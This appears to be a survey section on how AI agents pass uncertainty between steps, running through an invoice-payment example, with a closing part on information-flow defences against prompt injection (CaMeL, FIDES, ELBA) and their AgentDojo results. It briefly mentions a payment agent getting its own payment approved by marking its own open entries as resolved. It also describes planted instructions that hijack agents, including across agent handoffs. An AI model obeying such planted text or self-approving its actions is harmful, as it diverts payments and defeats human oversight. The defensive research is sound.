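Even a well-calibrated score measures only how much doubt there is, not what the doubt is about. A risk of 0.235 could come from the digit, the record or both. In *Confidence Laundering*, Shi and colleagues argue that weak search results, conflicting evidence and an ambiguous request can all produce the same score, although each needs a different remedy. They accept that a score is still useful where the risk is local and simple.

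AUQ (Agentic Uncertainty Quantification) responds by keeping words next to the number. At each step the model gives an action, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short explanation of its doubts. The agent stores all three with what it observed:

memory = { (observationᵢ, actionᵢ, confidenceᵢ, explanationᵢ) }

The prompts for later steps include this memory. Zhang and colleagues expect a written doubt to make the model more likely to gather information and less likely to commit itself. But this part of the method doesn't prevent the agent from acting.

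The second part starts when the confidence falls below a threshold, typically set between 0.8 and 1. The agent then holds its proposed action and receives a prompt to address the concerns in its own explanation. It generates several alternatives, three in the paper's experiments, and scores each action by adding the confidences of the alternatives with that action and dividing by the total number of alternatives. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the confidence at the lookup step is 0.85. Two of the alternatives are to call the supplier, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third is to accept the record, with a confidence of 0.95. Calling the supplier scores 0.57 and accepting the record scores 0.32, even though accepting the record had the highest individual confidence.

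Since 0.57 is still below the threshold, an agent that was using only its recent history would load the full history and reflect again. In some experiments the recent history covered only five steps, so the agent could miss an older doubt until it loaded the full history.

AUQ requires no training or access to token probabilities, but it relies on the model to identify when it is uncertain. If the lookup step reported a confidence of 0.98 because it had copied the record correctly, the agent would not reflect and might not mention the record's age.

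Zhang and colleagues also compare three ways to turn the stated confidences into one score for the run. They describe the last confidence (0.98 for the invoice) as a measure of the final decision, the average (0.9275) as a measure of overall quality, and the lowest (0.85) as a measure of the process, on the principle that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step.

### Passing on the alternatives in a hidden state

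Explanations add text that every later step must process, and the agent may phrase a doubt badly. Shi and colleagues instead propose passing on "latent uncertainty", the information in a model's hidden state that its result doesn't show but that helps a later step decide how far to trust that result. They describe three ways to pass it to the next step. A small program can turn it into a risk score, although this loses the detail. The system can also encode it as a few extra vectors in the next model's input, or pass on part of the internal state directly.

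The group's later method, LProp (Latent Uncertainty Propagation), gives this idea a definite form. As described by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, in November 2026, the first step passes on a list of candidate answers:

C = { (aᵢ, hᵢ, wᵢ) }

Here aᵢ is a candidate answer, wᵢ is its weight, and hᵢ is 64 numbers that summarize the model's hidden state for that candidate. The weights add up to 1. For a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, the list contains every permitted answer. For an open question, the model generates four answers, merges duplicates and adds a category for everything else. The next step receives this list, the question and any new evidence, but not the text that the first step read.

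When evidence arrives, LProp revises the weights:

new wᵢ ∝ [ (1 − α) bᵢ + α pᵢ ] × exp(ρᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the inherited weight, pᵢ is the weight the candidate would get from the new public evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the method relies on pᵢ. A small trained network computes the correction ρᵢ from the evidence and the candidate's 64 numbers. The symbol ∝ means that the method rescales the results to add up to 1.

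When α is zero, the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies an earlier probability by a factor that measures how well the evidence fits. Suppose the doubtful digit on the invoice is a 3 with a weight of 0.90 or an 8 with a weight of 0.10. If a new scan leads the network to give the 3 a correction of 0 and the 8 a correction of 3, the weight of the 8 rises to 0.69. The network learns this factor from examples with known answers, unlike in true Bayesian updating, so the factor may not suit a new kind of evidence.

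The 64 numbers can change too. In one version, the network calculates its response to the new evidence and to a reference, such as the question alone, and applies only the difference. This is meant to isolate the effect of the evidence.

Shi and colleagues describe one recorded case, a multiple-choice question in high-school statistics. The first step gave answer D a weight of 0.916 and the correct answer, B, only 0.051. After a separate step supplied a worked solution, B rose to 0.769 and D fell to 0.217. A check of that solution then raised B to 0.873. The uncertainty about the top answer, one minus its weight, rose from 0.08 to 0.23 and then fell to 0.13. A single risk score could have risen and fallen too, but it could not have identified B as the alternative. The researchers chose this case afterwards as an illustration, so it does not show how often such recoveries happen.

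A controlled comparison using the small model Qwen3-8B gives better evidence. The questions and evidence stayed the same across three versions, which differed in what the first step passed on. One passed only the candidates' probabilities, another passed a text summary of up to 128 tokens, and the full version passed both the probabilities and the hidden-state numbers.

| Test | Questions | Correct before new evidence | Correct after, probabilities only | Correct after, text summary | Correct after, full LProp |
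|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 1,000 | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no, several facts) | 480 | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| MMLU mathematics (multiple choice) | 314 | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (open answers) | 512 | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

The full version did best on all four tests, which supports the argument that a later step needs more than a number. But the text summary, which people can read, was only 2 to 15 questions behind, so it provided most of the gain over bare probabilities.

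LProp's advantage over text may be greater in token use. On BoolQ with the same model, it used an average of 578 tokens per question, compared with 4,733 for AUQ and 4,489 for UProp. The difference was proportionally smaller on HotpotQA, where LProp used 8,260 tokens and AUQ used 13,919. These counts exclude training, and Shi and colleagues caution that token savings do not translate directly into savings in time or memory.

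### Access, compatibility and human review

LProp works only if the developer can read the model's hidden states and the scores it gives to candidate answers. Many commercial models return only text, or text with token probabilities, so LProp cannot be used with them. The experiments used two models small enough for the researchers to run themselves, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers expect larger models to benefit too but did not test any.

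The numbers in a hidden state can also be interpreted only in relation to the model that produced them. A developer who replaces the model may have to retrain the parts that condense, read and revise its hidden states, even if the new model answers in the same format. This seriously restricts agent pipelines that combine models from several companies. A plain probability is easier to pass between models, although the models may be calibrated differently.

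Another limit is that LProp can recover a correct answer only if the first step listed it as a candidate. If the digit on the invoice is really a 5 and the list contains only 3 and 8, new evidence can move weight to the category for everything else but cannot produce the 5. Each list also covers only one question. Candidates for the digit would not include the possibility that the supplier record is out of date. The agent would need a second list for that, and some component would first have to recognise the second question.

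A person reviewing the payment could read the candidates and their weights but could not interpret the 64 numbers attached to each, so they could not tell whether the model's uncertainty about the scan came from a smudge or from an account number of the wrong length. Shi and colleagues recommend pairing hidden states with readable summaries or recovery rules when people need to inspect a decision. For the invoice, a useful summary would have to mention both the digit and the age of the record.

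## Keeping an itemised record of what is unresolved and what depends on it

An itemised record gives each open question its own entry and links it to everything that depends on the answer. The invoice would have one entry for the digit and another for the age of the supplier record. The main argument for separate entries is that a doubt matters to some actions and not to others. The two doubts together give a 0.235 risk of a factual error, but filing the invoice doesn't depend on either answer, whereas paying it depends on both.

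A developer could handle this case with a single score by setting a looser threshold for filing, which is easy to reverse. Different thresholds would not help if the agent also handled a second $40,000 invoice in the same run, with a clear account number and a supplier record updated that morning. The two payments would be equally costly to get wrong, so they deserve the same threshold, and a score for the whole run can't distinguish them. With an itemised record, the gate can look up the unresolved questions behind each payment, then either hold the payment until someone settles them or check whether it would be safe under every remaining answer. PropUQ-MAS would also separate the two payments, because it follows the links between outputs, but its score would not identify what the agent needs to find out.

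A later check can also close one entry and leave the other open. If a fresh lookup confirms the supplier record, the risk falls from 0.235 to 0.10. An agent that had stored only the 0.235 could not calculate the new figure. If the check instead shows that a claim was false, the agent can follow the links to find the conclusions it must withdraw.

### What each entry contains

Seven fields, which combine features of several published designs, are enough for the invoice.

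| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The doubtful digit is a 3 | The supplier record is still valid |
| Source | Scan reader, first page of the invoice | Supplier database, record nine months old |
| Kind of doubt | Unclear reading, 0.90 likely to be right | Possibly out of date, 0.85 likely to be valid |
| Alternatives | The digit is an 8 | The supplier's details have changed |
| What depends on it | Account number, "supplier verified", payment | "Supplier verified", payment |
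| Status | Open | Open |
| Resolved by | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

The claim has to be specific enough for a check to confirm or refute it. "The supplier is fine" is too vague. The source should identify the particular scan or database record, because a second copy of the same scan is not new evidence. The kind of doubt indicates the remedy, such as a better scan for an unclear digit or a fresh lookup for a record that may be out of date. A gate can use the alternatives to check whether a different answer would change what the agent should do.

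The last field must name the check that closed the entry, so that restating a claim can't close it by accident. A later step may restate a claim with more confidence without having checked it, as the summarising step did when it wrote "supplier verified".

### How the record changes during a run

The record grows as the agent works, and later checks reduce the number of open questions.

| Event | Change to the record | Open questions behind the payment |
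|---|---|---|
| The scan reader returns the account number | Entry 1 opens | No payment proposed yet |
| The lookup returns the supplier record | Entry 2 opens | No payment proposed yet |
| The agent writes "supplier verified" | The summary gets links to both entries | No payment proposed yet |
| The agent proposes the payment | The payment gets links to the summary and the account number | The digit and the supplier record |
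| A fresh lookup confirms the supplier record | Entry 2 closes, with the name and date of the lookup | The digit |
| A new scan confirms the 3 | Entry 1 closes, with a link to the new scan | None |

If the fresh lookup shows instead that the supplier record is out of date, the agent must withdraw the summary, the proposed payment and the claim that the record is valid. It can keep the account number, the invoice total and the filing, because none of them depends on the record. If the new scan shows that the digit is an 8, the agent must withdraw the account number, the summary and the payment, but the supplier record remains valid.

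In both cases, withdrawing "supplier verified" means that the statement needs new support. It doesn't mean that the supplier is a fraud.

### Truth maintenance

Programs that withdraw conclusions in this way date from the 1970s. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes the classic early design, and *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises how it works. A problem solver makes the inferences, and a separate program, the truth maintenance system, records a justification for each one. A statement is "in" (believed) if at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" otherwise.

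A justification consists of two lists of statements and is valid when every statement on the first list is in and every statement on the second is out. The second list makes default beliefs possible. For example, an agent could believe that the supplier record is valid as long as the statement "the supplier has reported a change" is out. Once the supplier reports a change, the belief goes out, and so does everything that depends on it and has no other valid justification.

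Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If it finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and gives one up. De Kleer objects that this is often too drastic. When two assumptions conflict, only the conclusions that depend on both are in doubt, and those that depend on just one may still be useful. The system also can't easily compare two possible solutions if it can hold only one at a time. De Kleer had met this problem in programs that diagnose faulty circuits, where each assumption is that a particular component works and the aim is to find the false one.

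His alternative labels every statement with the sets of assumptions that would support it. Take three assumptions about the invoice:

- A: the scan reader read the digit correctly
- B: the supplier record is still valid
- C: the person who confirmed the account number by telephone really works for the supplier

Suppose the scan and the record together support the conclusion that the account belongs to the supplier, and the telephone call supports it without them. The label of the conclusion is then:

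{ {A, B}, {C} }

The system builds the label by merging the assumptions behind each justification's premises, which gives {A, B} for the first justification and {C} for the second. It leaves out any set that contains another one, such as {A, C}, because C is already enough. It also leaves out any set known to be contradictory, which de Kleer calls a "nogood".

If B proves false, the system deletes {A, B} from the label, but {C} still supports the conclusion. If C also proves false, the label is empty and the conclusion has no support. To test whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions someone has accepted, the system checks whether they include every assumption in at least one of the label's sets. Here, accepting C is enough, as is accepting both A and B, but accepting only A is not.

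A simple list of links from the conclusion to A, B and C would not show whether the conclusion needs all three or whether some of them are alternatives.

### Why and where a database result came from

Database researchers faced a similar problem with query results. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. "Why" provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, and "where" provenance is the place the query copied it from.

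Suppose an agent asks a database for the approved supplier that uses a certain account, and gets a name. The "where" provenance is the cell that contains the name. The "why" provenance also includes the row that shows the approval. If someone cancels the approval, the name still matches its cell, but the supplier no longer meets the conditions of the query. An agent that stored only the location of the name would miss this.

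*Provenance in Databases*, a later survey by Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), also covers "how" provenance, which describes how the inputs combined. It can distinguish needing both A and B from needing only C, much as de Kleer's labels do.

*ULDBs* (Benjelloun, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2006) combines provenance and uncertainty in one database design. Its links connect the uncertainty in a query's result to the uncertainty in the data used to produce it. In the invoice case, such links would keep PropUQ-MAS from counting the doubtful digit twice, because both routes from the scan to the payment step lead back to entry 1.

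*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. In its example, a user asks how many accounts are connected to a particular account. The database returns the first 100 rows and reports a total of 343. If the agent keeps only the rows, a later step may mistake 100 for the answer.

Zhang's record of an output includes the agent's claims, the plan it followed, the result, the conditions on that result (such as whether it is complete), the dates and versions of the data, and the assumptions the agent made about the request. These conditions limit what later steps can conclude. For example, if the agent has seen only 100 of 343 rows and 12 of those meet some further requirement, the true count could be anywhere from 12 to 255, because any of the 243 unseen rows might also meet it. If someone later corrects the underlying data, the links between the data and the saved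 answer mark the answer as possibly out of date before anyone reuses it.

Zhang argues that the database has to record these conditions at the time, because no model, however capable, can reconstruct a fact about completeness that the database never reported. Running the query again may not help either, because the data may have changed or may come from a service that can't repeat the request. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the record in a working system.

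### Dependency-tethered memory

The clearest experimental evidence for recording dependencies comes from *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a study of agents that verify software and other objects before publishing them. An agent with long-term memory can skip a check if it remembers that the object passed. But an object passes only if everything it depends on also passes, so a correct memory can become false without any change to the object itself.

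In one of their simulated histories, a software library passed in the first session. The library used a model signed with a cryptographic key. In session 23, the user relayed a notice that the key was no longer valid. In session 29, the user asked the agent to publish the library. The notice mentioned only the key and the request mentioned only the library, so an agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts found a record that the library had passed and published it.

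The Tether method adds one field to each stored check result, listing the exact object versions the result depends on. A language model fills in this list when it stores the result, while it still has the relevant information. Before each new request, a program follows these links through the whole memory. If anything a passing result depends on has failed, is unsettled, or has a newer version mentioned in the memory, the program presents the result to the agent as unsettled. The agent never sees the links, only that it has no valid result to rely on, so it checks again.

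The main test covered 720 requests in 60 simulated histories, with 2,903 decisions on whether to publish an object. In 1,364 of those decisions, the object should have failed because of a fault in something it depended on.

| Method | Share of those 1,364 objects published | Checks per object, all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Memory of separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
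| Mem0 (existing memory system) | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem (existing memory system) | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti (existing memory system) | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Distrust all earlier passes after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether needed 2.54 checks per request, 37 percent fewer than the 4.05 needed to check everything. Almost all the savings came from objects that no failure had affected, which the agent checked only 0.15 times each. Distrusting all earlier passes after any failure was just as safe but took 32 percent more checks than Tether, because it ignored which results depended on the failed item.

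Having the relevant facts did not always stop the agent from publishing faulty objects. When the agent with ordinary memory had a record of the fault in view but decided without a check, it published 199 of 318 failing objects. In another version, the researchers showed the agent the records behind each result and let it draw its own conclusion. It then published 2.6 percent of the objects with faults in their dependencies, compared with Tether's 0.3 percent, and used 55 percent more tokens. These results support Doyle's division of labour, in which a separate program tracks dependencies.

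Tether also withdrew 9.6 percent of the passing results that were still correct, always because the memory contained a reference to a newer version of something the result depended on. A successful re-check doesn't clear this trigger, so the agent may have to repeat the check at each later request.

The histories were artificial, and users stated the dependencies explicitly in pasted documents. When users stated a dependency in a different session from the check that relied on it, the model failed to record some of the links, so the rate of unsafe publication rose to between 9.4 and 22.1 percent.

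### Checking what the next statement rests on

Tether covers only claims that an object has passed a check. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to anything that people or models assert in a conversation. A language model reads each message and classifies it as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising, undermining, revising or resolving. A conventional program then updates a map of claims and the links between them. Each entry is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

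Before releasing the model's next statement, the program finds its entry and follows the links back. The statement is "grounded" only if every entry along the way is active or resolved. A statement with no entry counts as ungrounded, and the system flags it for another attempt, withdrawal or human review. This check requires no further call to a language model, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the map.

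The program can also follow the links forwards to find everything that depends on a withdrawn claim. In one scenario the researchers wrote, a team chooses software for editing documents together, based on three assumptions about how people will use it. When one of those assumptions later changes, the program should flag the choice of software but not a separate decision about access rights.

He and colleagues tested how much it matters to search the whole chain of dependencies rather than only direct dependents. They gave the program the correct dependencies for 64 what-if questions from 16 case files. Searching only direct dependents found exactly the right set for 13 questions, while searching the whole chain did so for all 64. In the invoice case, a direct search from the supplier record could find "supplier verified" but miss the payment that relies on it.

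The language model GPT-4o did nearly as well on the same questions. It was right in all 64 cases when given only the relevant chain, and in 61 when given the full text of about 51,000 tokens. The program's main advantages on this test are therefore that it takes little compute and gives the same answer every time.

The map also improved question answering when facts changed. In one benchmark, a model receives a long list of facts, with later entries replacing 35 to 40 percent of them, and has to give the current values. With ordinary retrieval, which doesn't mark outdated passages, five models correctly answered 4 to 13 percent of the questions that required several linked facts. With the map, they correctly answered 64 to 74 percent. The benchmark supplied the updates in structured form for this comparison. On the shorter lists, having GPT-4o extract the updates from plain text instead changed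 accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points for the three models tested.

On long open-ended conversations, the map raised the average score from 0.202 to 0.249 for questions whose evidence was later revised. Where all the evidence still stood, it made no significant difference (0.347 with the map, 0.353 without). An agent would therefore gain little where facts rarely change. The five models were small or old by late 2026, and they answered questions instead of taking actions, so the results don't show how many harmful actions such a map would prevent.

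### Unknowns with owners and expiry dates

An entry in such a record is of little use if nobody has to act on it. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes a "residual unknown register" for security work with AI agents, which lists what remains untested, unexplained, unavailable or outside the available evidence. One entry might be that an agent tested a software patch against the known attacks but not against related ones.

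Dykstra wants each unknown to relate to a specific claim, belong to a specific person or role, and be able to trigger a response. That response might be more testing, a limited release or narrower permissions for the agent. Entries can also expire. An organisation might tolerate incomplete evidence when containing an emergency but not when setting a permanent policy.

This suggests two more fields for the invoice, an owner and a deadline. The accounts department might own the question about the supplier record and have to settle it before the invoice is due. Dykstra also argues that an agent that proposes a change should not control the register that the change's approval depends on. Otherwise the payment agent could get its own payment approved by marking both entries as resolved.

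Dykstra suggests testing such a system by changing something, such as a software dependency or an agent's permissions, and measuring how long the system takes to identify which claims no longer hold. The paper is conceptual and reports no such tests.

### A proposed common format

Agents from different companies need a common format to exchange entries. *MARC* (c4tz, 2026), published under a pseudonym, proposes one for part of this information. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the series used by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The latest version is dated 3 May 2026 and expired on 4 November. It was meant as an informational document, not as a standard.

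MARC would standardise what a system reports each time it decides what to do next. The report includes:

- an estimate, made before answering, of whether the system can handle the request
- scores for five kinds of doubt: an ambiguous request, missing evidence, limited ability, conflicting evidence and a safety constraint
- the most suitable remedy, such as asking the user or retrieving more information
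- one of seven actions: answer, clarify, retrieve, use a tool, deliberate, abstain or escalate
- a low, medium or high confidence level, with a label for what the confidence is about

The last label addresses a problem that Xia and colleagues describe, in which a figure's meaning changes between steps. Without the label, "low" could refer either to the answer or to the decision to ask a question.

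But MARC describes a decision, not the individual claims behind it. It puts insufficient and outdated evidence in the same class, so the unclear digit and the old supplier record would share one score for missing evidence. Optional identifiers can link a decision to an earlier one, but no field lists what a claim depends on. The draft explicitly leaves provenance to other systems and warns that a MARC record doesn't prove that the reported confidence or source of doubt is correct. MARC could supply a shared vocabulary for the "kind of doubt" field, but not the links that let an agent withdraw a conclusion.

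### Whether the record grows without limit

A long-running agent makes thousands of small assumptions, and a record of all of them could become too large to use. Dykstra asks only for critical assumptions to be visible. A reasonable rule is to open an entry only if a different answer could change an action that the agent might still take. For example, a smudge on a supplier's fax number would not need an entry unless the agent planned to send a fax. This rule depends on judging correctly what will matter later.

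The links take up little space. In Tether, each one needed about 80 bytes, and together they made up 11 percent of the stored memory. Following them typically took 0.07 milliseconds per request. He et al.'s program found the dependents of a withdrawn claim in less than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns of conversation, because the time depended on the number of affected claims and not on the length of the history.

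The model doesn't have to read the whole record either. On the benchmark with changing facts, He and colleagues' program selected only the entries relevant to each question, which kept prompts between 97 and 174 tokens. A prompt with the full list of facts reached 114,500 tokens.

Writing the record takes more resources than storing or searching it. GPT-4o used 96,600 tokens to turn a list of about 6,000 tokens into entries, and 494,700 tokens for a list of about 32,000. It took about 16 questions for this to save tokens compared with rereading the full list for every question. An agent that consults its record only once or twice would use more tokens than it saves. Tether's links took fewer tokens to produce, adding 21 percent to the tokens used for writing memory, but they cover only one kind of claim.

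Growth is a more serious problem for a system that tracks combinations of assumptions. De Kleer points out that n assumptions allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions. His system avoids listing them all by storing only the smallest sets that support each statement. Even so, with 20 assumptions it could have to store as many as 184,756 sets for a single statement, each containing 10 assumptions. Tether and Grounded Continuation avoid this growth by storing each link once instead of listing combinations. But a plain list of links treats every item as necessary, so a conclusion with two independent supports may lose its standing when only one of them fails. The map by He and colleagues can avoid this if someone enters the two supports as separate arguments for the same claim.

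No test has yet shown how these records behave over years of use. Tether's main test used histories of 24 to 33 sessions. Deleting entries by age would be risky, since the notice about the key arrived 22 sessions after the check it undermined. It is safer to remove an entry when nothing depends on it. The entry for the digit could move to an archive once the payment has reached the supplier, unless the agent saves the account number for the next invoice.

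## Labelling data by its source and limiting what it can trigger

Security engineers handle the same handoffs by marking each value with its source, carrying the mark through every later step, and using fixed rules to decide what a marked value may influence. This doesn't require estimating uncertainty. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. Filters and better training stop many of these instructions, but Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that these defences are probabilistic and give no firm assurance. By contrast, a rule that outside text may never choose the recipient of a payment holds however persuasive the text is.

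Some fixed rules don't depend on the source. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a check, developed at APort Technologies, that compares each tool call with a signed list of what the agent may do. The paper's sample list caps a single payment at $5,000, which would stop the $40,000 invoice whatever account it named. But a $4,000 payment to the wrong account would pass, because the check examines the action, not the content that prompted it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decision at a tool call has to combine the history of who delegated the authority to act with the history of where the content that prompted the action came from.

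### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, tracks the second of these histories. Each piece of data gets a label. An integrity label states how far to trust the data's source, and a confidentiality label states who may read the data. The simplest integrity scheme has two labels in a fixed order:

trusted ⊑ untrusted

The symbol ⊑ means that data with the first label may flow to places that accept the second, but not the reverse. When a step combines several inputs, its result takes the least trusted label among them. This operation is called a join and written ⊔:

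trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

Labels can also be sets of people. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. For integrity, a label instead lists everyone who could have written to a file. The summary's label combines the lists from both files, because anyone on either list could have influenced the summary.

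Labels are hard to track through a language model because nobody can see exactly which parts of a prompt shaped its answer. Costa and colleagues therefore label the answer with the join of all the labels in the prompt. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against a policy. One of their policies allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient may read its contents.

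For the invoice, the labels work out as follows.

| Item | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Request to handle the invoice | The user | Trusted |
| Account number and amount | A page from outside the company | Untrusted |
| Supplier record | The company's own database | Trusted |
| "Supplier verified" | The page and the supplier record | Untrusted |
| Proposed payment | The summary, the account number and the amount | Untrusted |

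The gate holds the payment. It could still allow the agent to file the invoice if the policy lets untrusted text go into storage. Neither decision uses the scan reader's 0.90 or the record's 0.85, so the gate would hold the payment even if the scan reader reported full confidence in every digit.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a Google DeepMind design. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a short program for the whole task. For the invoice, the program might read the page, extract the account number, look up the supplier and make the payment. A quarantined model reads the page and returns the account number, but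 has no access to tools.

A third component, the interpreter, runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. At each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, then either allows the call or refuses it with a reason.

Separating the two models guarantees that text on the page cannot add a step to the program. The text can still affect which existing branch of the program runs, and it can change the value that the quarantined model extracts. The policy check is meant to guard against changed values. Nikolaou and colleagues give a payment rule that forbids taking either the recipient or the amount from an untrusted source. Taking the account number from the supplier record would satisfy the rule for the recipient, but the amount would still come from the invoice. The agent would also need a trusted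 source for the amount, such as the company's purchase order.

The guarantee depends on data keeping its labels at each handoff. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected several agents that each ran CaMeL and found that the protection could fail between them. One agent treated text from a database as untrusted but then included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. In tests with five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels.

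### FIDES

CaMeL plans the whole task before reading any data. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), the Microsoft design by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model sees each result before choosing the next step. So a single untrusted result in the prompt makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted.

FIDES avoids this by hiding such results. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the prompt's, the program stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also ask a separate model without tools to summarise the contents, and the summary goes into a new variable with its own label. Because each argument keeps its own label, a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message while letting the text depend on a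 web search.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can prevent forbidden direct flows of data. It does not cover indirect flows, where someone learns a secret from which tools the agent calls. They argue that preventing these too would block almost every useful action once the agent had read anything secret.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the model and no attack under way, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

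| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Under attack, the ordinary agent without policies carried out 152 planted instructions. With the policies on, the researchers judged that no attack on any agent really succeeded. Hiding data recovered much of the lost usefulness except in the travel tasks, where the policies allowed many tools to run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. The stronger model o1 raised FIDES to 68 percent on travel.

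In this test, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company deploying an agent doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to mark more of them, and its agent would probably complete fewer tasks.

### Results from 2026

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks at comparable task performance. Later tests also found that it stops nearly all the attacks, but their results for task performance vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026), *Kairos* (2026) and *TraceGrant* (2026), which propose rival defences, each reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) did too, using only the 21 Slack tasks but four 2026 models.

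| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| *Kairos* | About 40% | 0.4% |
| *TraceGrant* | About 75% | 1.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, policies on | 19–29% | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, policies off | 62–81% | None |

The last two rows suggest one reason for the spread. With the same models and tasks, switching on the data policies reduced the number of completed tasks from between 13 and 17 to between 4 and 6. A score for CaMeL therefore means little unless we know which policies were enforced. The division into two models also lowers task success. Peters-Gill and colleagues enforced no data policies, and CaMeL still lowered success on a benchmark of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve.

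Zhou and colleagues' own system, ELBA, completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies on, about twice as many as CaMeL. An ELBA agent writes small programs in Haskell, a programming language that can reject forbidden kinds of action before a program runs. An existing software library tracks the labels while the program runs. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the agent read data before writing its next program, but the agent's permissions fall to match what it has read. This flexibility made ELBA about three times slower than CaMeL.

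All four models resisted every AgentDojo attack even without policies, so the researchers simulated a worst case by forcing ELBA's sub-agents to obey any planted instruction they read. Between 16 and 42 percent of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. However, the policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed from 67–76 percent to 40–48 percent.

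### When labels spread to everything

The main objection to labelling is that the join can make labels more restrictive but never less, so after enough steps almost everything is untrusted and the gate blocks almost every action. Engineers call this label creep. It happened in the FIDES tests, where many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the prompt untrusted, and the policies then blocked most banking actions.

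Rearranging the agents can reduce how far labels spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of abstract tasks without using a language model. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents held all the tools that return sensitive data. But more direct links also mean more links to monitor, and labels kept spreading even in the ideal layout. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

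One way is to extract very little, so FIDES can require the separate model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and record that form in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, too little to hold a hidden instruction, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text. The published scores don't measure the benefit of these fixed forms, because Costa and colleagues left them out of the version they tested.

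Narrow extraction is safer for some questions about the invoice than for others. The agent could safely check whether the invoice lists the same account as the supplier record and, if it does, pay the account in the record. Extracting the account number itself is riskier because a fixed format keeps out instructions but not a fraudulent account number, which fits the format as well as a genuine one.

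Another way is endorsement, an explicit decision to raise a value's label after a check. For the invoice, an employee could call the supplier on a phone number from the company's own files to confirm the account number, then mark it as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) extends FIDES by giving the agent the policies and the label of its own prompt. The agent can then plan around a restriction or ask a person to endorse a value before revealing it.

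Asking a person every time would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, and strict isolation would rule out most realistic tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) therefore proposes automatic endorsement for these agents. Its checks are meant to stop an attacker from getting a value of their choice endorsed, though the attacker can still make an endorsement fail. This works only if the user's request is specific enough to check against, which it isn't when the user asks the agent to follow whatever instructions are on the screen.

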